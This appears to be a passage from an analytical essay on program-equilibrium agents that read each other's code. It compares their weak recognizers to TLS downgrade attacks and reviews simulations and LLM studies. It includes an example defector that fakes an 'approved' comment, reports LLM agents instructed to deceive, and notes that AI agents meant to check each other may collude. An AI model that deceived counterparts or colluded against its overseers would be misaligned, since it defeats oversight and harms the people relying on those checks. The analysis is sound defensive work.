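Separation doesn't stop C from passing the "approved" test, because the comment is what this test checks for. Separate keys would have confined the damage in DROWN to connections that used SSL 2.0. A multi-scheme agent has no such limit, since it cooperates in the same way whichever test its partner passes. A's designer could add one by allowing only small deals with agents that pass just the weak test. At a tenth of the usual stakes, C would get 0.4 instead of 4, and A would lose 0.1 compared with mutual defection.

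### Verifying the combined implementation

The code for ordinary RSA and the code for export RSA could each be correct, yet a program that combined them could be vulnerable to FREAK. Adding a defence can also create a vulnerability. Bhargavan and colleagues give an example from RSA key exchange in TLS, where the client includes the newest version number it supports in the encrypted secret. If someone has tampered with the version in the client's offer, it won't match the number in the secret. Many servers' responses revealed whether the numbers matched, and attackers could use this information to decrypt secrets.

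Because checking a complete implementation is hard, Bhargavan and colleagues extract by hand the part of a protocol that determines the mode. They then prove that any downgrade of the full protocol would also be a downgrade of this smaller protocol. This makes the proofs manageable, but the method can't find a programming error like the one behind FREAK.

A multi-scheme agent can fail in the same way. Here two tests share a variable:

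```
target = agent    # the program that the counterpart must cooperate with

def is_listed(other):
    global target
    target = DUPOC
    return other in checked_programs

def proof_of_cooperation(other):
    return proof("other cooperates with target")
```

The list contains only programs that the designer has checked against A, so `is_listed` never accepts a defector. The proof search is also safe by itself, because it checks whether the counterpart cooperates with A. But a line in `is_listed`, left over from an older agent, changes the variable that the proof search uses from A to DUPOC. Suppose A meets OnlyDupoc, which cooperates only with DUPOC. `is_listed` rejects it, but the proof search then checks whether it cooperates with DUPOC and accepts it. A gets 0 and OnlyDupoc gets 4. A designer who tested each function separately would find nothing wrong. Running the proof search first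 wouldn't reliably fix this, because the variable would still be wrong for the next counterpart if A kept running.

The designer should therefore prove that the finished agent is not exploitable, because no finite set of test programs can establish this.

For the proof search, the designer has to show that a program really cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove this in general. For programs that halt, it is enough to add the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, as PrudentBot does. If such a program defected, Peano Arithmetic could prove this by following the program's steps. It would then prove both that the program cooperates and that it defects, which the axiom rules out.

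A successful proof rules out C and every other defector, as long as A reads the code that its counterpart runs. The proof doesn't stop an intermediary from altering that code, or a counterpart from steering A towards S2, since S2 is a form of cooperation. The proof must fail while the "approved" test is in place, so the designer has to delete the test and give up D. Every later change to A requires a new proof.

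### Inspecting the counterpart's list

A TLS client normally sees only what the server has chosen. In TLS 1.3, the server may also send a list of the groups it supports, but Rescorla's standard forbids the client to act on this list before the handshake has succeeded, and allows it to use the list only for later connections. In SSH, each side sees the other's list of supported algorithms before choosing, but still has to rely on that list.

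An agent that reads source code can check which schemes its counterpart supports, so A could refuse S2 whenever the counterpart's program also contains S1. Suppose the counterpart uses S1 only with agents that never accept S2 from it, and S2 with all others. If A accepts S2, it gets 3. If A follows this rule, the counterpart can see that A will never accept S2 from it, so it names S1 and both get 5. A server that receives a fallback signal makes a similar check, but it depends on the client to send the signal.

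The rule fails if the counterpart's designer deletes S1 and submits a program containing only S2. An honest designer who never had S1 could have written the same program, so even a better recognizer couldn't tell the two apart.

Inspection doesn't stop C either, because DefectBot has no better scheme to offer and so the rule never applies to it. The rule works against an intermediary only if the code reaches A unaltered. If he can remove S1 from the code on its way to A, an honest counterpart looks like a legacy program, and legacy programs keep their access because they share no better scheme with A.

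The rule sometimes makes A do worse with honest partners. If the counterpart contains S1 but A's search can't confirm that the counterpart will use it, A refuses S2 and gets 2 instead of 3.

### The six defences compared

| Defence | Intermediary attacker | Counterpart attacker | Legacy counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the negotiation and tie each test to the whole program | exposed, if the agents know each other's keys | stopped only where a test asked about the wrong program or scheme | lost if A insists on signatures |
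| Signal a fallback | exposed, if the counterpart is honest and he can't remove the signal | not stopped | kept |
| Disable weak options | can't force the weak test, but can still disrupt cooperation | can't use the weak test | lost |
| Separate the evidence for each scheme | can't reuse evidence from elsewhere | can't reuse evidence, but can still pass a weak test | kept, unless it relies on unlabelled certificates |
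| Verify the combined agent | not stopped | defectors stopped once the designer has removed every unsound test; steering to S2 still possible | lost if it relied on a test that the designer removed |
| Inspect the counterpart's list | stopped only if the code arrives unaltered | not stopped if the program contains only the weak scheme | kept |

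## What keeping a weak scheme gains and costs

Deleting the "approved" test protects agent A from the defector C, but A can then no longer cooperate with the legacy program D. Whether A should delete the test depends on how many honest counterparts A can reach only through it and how many attackers can pass it.

### Four schemes that already work together

One reason to add recognizers is to help agents built on different schemes recognise each other, though the best-known schemes mostly do so without them. Oesterheld proves that DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the epsilon-grounded Fair Bot all cooperate with one another, and that every pair of them is a program equilibrium. The theorem requires the Fair Bot's ε to be above 0 and at most 2/3, and PrudentBot's threshold θ to be at most 1 − ε, so that PrudentBot tolerates the Fair Bot's occasional cooperation with DefectBot.

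The proof for DUPOC and the Fair Bot shows why such different programs cooperate. Let P be the statement "the Fair Bot cooperates with DUPOC".

1. If P has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates with the Fair Bot.
2. If DUPOC cooperates with the Fair Bot, P is true. The Fair Bot either cooperates outright, with probability ε, or runs DUPOC and copies its answer, which is also "cooperate".
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The formal system can prove this from the code of the two programs.
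4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself.
5. DUPOC finds that proof and cooperates, and by step 2 the Fair Bot cooperates too.

Neither player can do better with another program. DUPOC cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so nobody can get more than 3 from it. Against the Fair Bot, consider a program that cooperates with probability q. The Fair Bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this game, a player gets 1, plus 3 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The program's average payoff is therefore:

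```
1 + 3(ε + (1 - ε)q) - q  =  1 + 3ε + (2 - 3ε)q
```

If ε is at most 2/3, this never falls as q rises, so a program can't do better than to cooperate every time.

CIMCIC and the Fair Bot don't need Löb's theorem to cooperate. CIMCIC looks for a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates if CIMCIC does, and this implication follows directly from the Fair Bot's code.

Cooperate with Copies defects against everything but its own copies, so a recognizer for it can't help A. Among the other four schemes, an agent with only DUPOC's recognizer can cooperate with every partner that an agent with all four recognizers could.

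Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but they could matter for PrudentBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* examines a version of PrudentBot that uses the same formal system and the same proof limit, k characters, for both of its checks. Before it cooperates with DUPOC, it must prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. DUPOC does defect, because its own search of proofs up to k characters fails, but proving that failure may take more than k characters.

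Nobody knows whether this PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC and its own copies, because that depends on an open problem about how long a proof of consistency has to be. If the proof fits within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with all of them. If it doesn't, PrudentBot and each of these partners defect against each other and get 1 instead of 3.

### Counterparts that a proof search misses

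Extra recognizers could be more useful with programs outside this group. One candidate is CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* argues that DUPOC exploits CUPOD, and the proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

The argument swaps the two actions. This works because an axiom of the paper's formal system makes one action the number 0 and the other 1, without specifying which is which. If "defect" took more symbols to write than "cooperate", the swap could change the length of a proof, and the argument would fail for length limits between the two lengths.

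Suppose A contains DUPOC's recognizer, and its designer adds a test that accepts exact copies of CUPOD. This test is sound for the whole agent. Once A cooperates with CUPOD, the statement that A defects is false, so CUPOD finds no proof of it and cooperates. Each gets 3. Without the test, A would have got 4 and CUPOD 0, so A loses 1 unit from the change and CUPOD gains 3. A gains 2 units from a new partner only if the two would otherwise have defected against each other.

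Honest programs that A can't analyse are more promising candidates. The paper shows how hard the analysis is even for very short programs. It considers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The researchers settled 69 of these and reduced the other nine to open questions about proof length. The formal development took about two months and 159,000 lines, most of which language models wrote. The researchers proved how the programs behave instead of running them, because the programs' searches would take impractically long.

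An agent in practical use would probably need less demanding tests than this, such as a simulation, an auditor's certificate or a comment. Without them, it would fail to recognize many honest partners.

### Two weak recognizers can be better than one

Nobody seems to have published estimates of the gains and losses from such tests, but Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose A adds an unsound recognizer to its sound ones. A gains 2 from each honest counterpart that only the new recognizer accepts (3 instead of 1) and loses 1 to each attacker who passes (0 instead of 1). If 10% of A's counterparts are attackers who can pass, the recognizer raises A's total payoff only if it brings in more than 5% of all counterparts as new honest partners.

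Now suppose A's designer has two weak recognizers to choose from. One would bring in 4% of all counterparts as new honest partners, and the other a different 3%. The change in A's average payoff per encounter is:

```
first recognizer alone:    2 × 0.04 - 0.10 = -0.02
second recognizer alone:   2 × 0.03 - 0.10 = -0.04
both together:             2 × 0.07 - 0.10 = +0.04
```

Using both recognizers produces a net gain, even though using either one alone produces a net loss. An attacker needs only one recognizer to exploit, so adding the second brings in more honest partners without bringing in more attackers. A designer who evaluates each recognizer separately would therefore reject both.

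For the same reason, removing only one of two weak recognizers does not make A safer. The attackers use the other one, and A loses honest partners. Similarly, a server that dropped export RSA after FREAK but kept export Diffie-Hellman was still vulnerable to Logjam.

A loss of 1 is mild. If A gives its partners money or access to data, an attacker could do far more damage. This table shows A's average gain or loss per encounter as the loss to each attacker grows:

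| Loss per attacker | Both recognizers | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.36 | −0.42 | −0.44 | 0 |

Above 1.4, A does best with neither recognizer. But in every row, keeping just one is worse than keeping both. A designer who removes one recognizer and checks the results would see them get worse, and might stop before removing the other.

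The designer can also judge the weak recognizers by the share of honest counterparts among those that only they accept. In this example, that share is 7 in 17, or about 41%. If each honest counterpart brings a gain of 2 and each attacker a loss of 1, keeping the recognizers is worthwhile when more than a third of these counterparts are honest. The share must exceed half if each attacker causes a loss of 2, and five sixths if the loss is 10.

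Limiting A to small deals with these counterparts doesn't change that share, because the gain and the loss shrink together. A recognizer that loses at full stakes also loses at smaller stakes, but more slowly.

The advice to keep both or neither assumes that every attacker can pass either recognizer. Suppose the full 10% can pass the first, but only 1% can pass the second. Keeping only the second then gains 2 × 0.03 − 0.01, or 0.05 per encounter, compared with 0.04 for keeping both. Removing the first now helps, because most attackers can't switch to the second.

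A simulation recognizer with ε = 0.05 accepts DefectBot one time in twenty, so if 10% of counterparts are DefectBots, A loses only 0.005 per encounter. The recognizer is a net gain for A if it brings in more than 0.25% of all counterparts as new honest partners.

### When honest counterparts have a reason to switch

The calculation so far assumes that the share of attackers stays at 10% whatever A does. This is optimistic, because an unsound recognizer rewards defection. A counterpart that cooperates with A gets 3. If its designer changes it to defect and still pass the weak test, it gets 4, and A's payoff from it falls from 3 to 0.

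With both weak recognizers, A gains 0.04 per encounter. A loses 3 for each counterpart that switches, so the gain disappears if about 1.3% of all counterparts switch. The same thing happened when A accepted scheme S2, which gave designers who also had S1 a reason to leave S1 out.

### How long servers kept old TLS versions

The benefit of a weak option can also shrink over time. Suppose attackers stay at 10%, but the number of honest partners that A reaches only through its two weak recognizers falls by a fifth each year. Their share drops from 7% to 5.6% after one year and about 4.5% after two, which is below the 5% that A needs. A designer who calculated this only once would keep the recognizers too long.

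Many web server operators kept old versions of TLS enabled long after most clients had switched to newer ones. DigiCert (2018) reported that 88% of 150,000 monitored websites supported TLS 1.0 and 85% supported TLS 1.1. On many of these sites, clients used the two versions for less than a tenth of connections. Export Diffie-Hellman was a more extreme case. Modern browsers never chose it, but Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of popular HTTPS sites supported it in 2015.

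The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards, formally retired the old versions late:

| Version | Formally retired |
|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | June 2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | March 2021 |
| TLS 1.1 | March 2021 |

The IETF's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021) came 22 years after TLS 1.0 was released and 13 years after TLS 1.2 became the recommended version. One of the IETF's reasons is that removing old versions leaves attackers fewer targets and operators fewer settings to get wrong. Böck (2021), in *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1*, notes that the decision only made existing practice official.

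However, many websites were slow to remove old protocols. A 2021 report by the security company F5 Labs, described in TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols*, concluded that this was a bigger problem than the slow adoption of new ones. When about a quarter of web servers supported TLS 1.3, the SANS Internet Storm Center found that support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had barely fallen in six months. It didn't consider this a serious problem, because most browsers wouldn't use those versions unless someone had configured them to. That reasoning applies to POODLE, which needed a browser willing to use an old version, but not to DROWN, which needed only a server that supported one.

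By 2026, very few popular sites still depended on an old version. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, gives these counts:

| Version | Sites in June 2022 | Sites in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 378,162 | 576,464 |
| TLS 1.2 | 180,121 | 70,395 |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLS 1.0 | 512 | 106 |

The scan seems to count each site once, under the version the site and the scanner agreed on, so it doesn't show how many sites still accept TLS 1.0 alongside a newer version, which is the number that matters for downgrade attacks.

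Still, by these counts, a browser would gain very little by keeping TLS 1.0. It would reach 106 more sites out of about 647,000, or one in 6,100. If we treat all sites as equally popular and apply the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, which differ from those of real connections, keeping TLS 1.0 is worthwhile only if fewer than one connection in about 3,050 meets an attacker who can exploit it.

### Simulated populations of programs

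A browser developer can scan the web to see what servers support, but A's designer has no comparable population of source-reading agents to measure. Researchers have, however, simulated some such agents.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* lets eight programs compete under replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share of the population grows if the program earns more than average. The eight are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate their opponent. One of those four, TitForTatBot, does whatever its opponent would do against CooperateBot. The payoffs are all 1 lower than in the examples above, which doesn't affect which programs grow.

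All 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived each time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 cases, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived as well.

CooperateBot survives, although anyone can exploit it, because DefectBot does badly against the other agents. Suppose two thirds of the population are CooperateBots and one third are DUPOCs. With the payoffs used above, DefectBot gets 4 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each DUPOC, an average of 3. CooperateBots and DUPOCs also get 3 from each other, so DefectBot has no advantage unless CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population.

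This might seem to protect A's weak test too, as long as most other agents don't have one. But an attacker who reads source code can choose its victims:

```
def selective(other):      # approved
    if other == A:
        return "defect"
    if proof("other cooperates with selective"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

This program gets 4 against A, which accepts the comment, and 3 against every DUPOC, by the usual argument from Löb's theorem. It therefore scores higher than an honest program, however rare A is.

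The eight-program library contains nothing like this. The closest program in the paper is DupocTrollBot, which the researchers added as a robustness test. It cooperates with everyone except exact copies of DUPOC. It can't exploit DUPOC, which defects in return, but it cooperates with DefectBot and so helps DefectBot survive. With this program and a similar one aimed at CUPOD in the library, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, down from 100%. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image as well brought the figure back to 100%. The outcome depends on which programs the researchers include, and none of their libraries contains an agent with a weak recognizer like A's.

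The same paper also varies how much the programs can learn about each other. Each program receives a signal that removes some fraction of its uncertainty about which of the eight it faces. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. The lowest fraction at which full cooperation becomes an equilibrium depends on how cautious the programs are, and on whether the signal reflects similar behaviour or similar code:

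| Probability required | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With a required probability of 80% and a signal based on behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at 0.47. At 0.48, every simulated population reaches full cooperation. (These figures assume an unfavourable answer to the open question about proof length. With a favourable answer, there is no single threshold.)

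A theorem in the paper applies more directly to the "approved" test. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that takes a different action without changing what the other player sees. Then reading programs doesn't change the outcomes of the equilibria without randomisation, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This would apply to two agents that looked only at each other's comments, because a defector can carry the same comment as an honest program. A benefits from its weak test only while some counterparts, such as old programs that nobody updates, don't respond to this incentive to defect.

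The paper treats cooperation as something to prevent, mainly because AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work may collude instead. From an overseer's point of view, the 2 units A gains from each new partner may be someone else's loss, even if the recognizer is perfectly sound.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

People chose the programs in these simulations, and each is only a few lines long. Future counterparts may be programs that language models write. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read strategic code and what programs they write when they play against each other.

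The reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on names such as "Tit for Tat". Models were less accurate on strategies that use chance. Newer models would probably do better.

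A designer could use such a model as a recognizer for programs too complicated for a proof search. Suppose it wrongly accepts 16% of attackers and correctly accepts 84% of honest programs. If 10% of counterparts are attackers, A would lose an average of 0.016 per encounter by accepting them. A's gains would exceed this loss if the proof search misses more than about 1% of honest counterparts.

That estimate is probably too favourable. SPARC's question is how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, not how it treats A, so even a perfect answer would leave A with the flaw that OnlyDupoc exploited, a test about the wrong program. Also, nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a reader. An attacker could try many versions of a defecting program against the same model and submit one that the model accepts. If most attackers did this, the error rate among them would be far above 16%.

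In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before the next stage, the agents could read each other's programs and revise their own. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others were also told to avoid deception, and a third group was told to deceive where that helped.

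The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative ones lost only moderately to the other two types, and they often wrote defences against the code they had seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit for tat. They analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and later relied more on how the opponent had played.

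Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran their own replicator dynamics on the average scores. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the share of attackers could end up near zero or near 100%, depending on where it started. This is less encouraging than the eight-program simulation, in which every population ended in cooperation.

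A's designer can't replace the assumed 10% with either result, because the agents in this experiment all used one model and met the same opponent repeatedly. They could punish a defection in later rounds, while A may meet each counterpart only once. However, only the deceptive agents often wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead the opponent, according to another language model that classified the programs. An attacker would need this kind of code to pass A's weakest recognizer.
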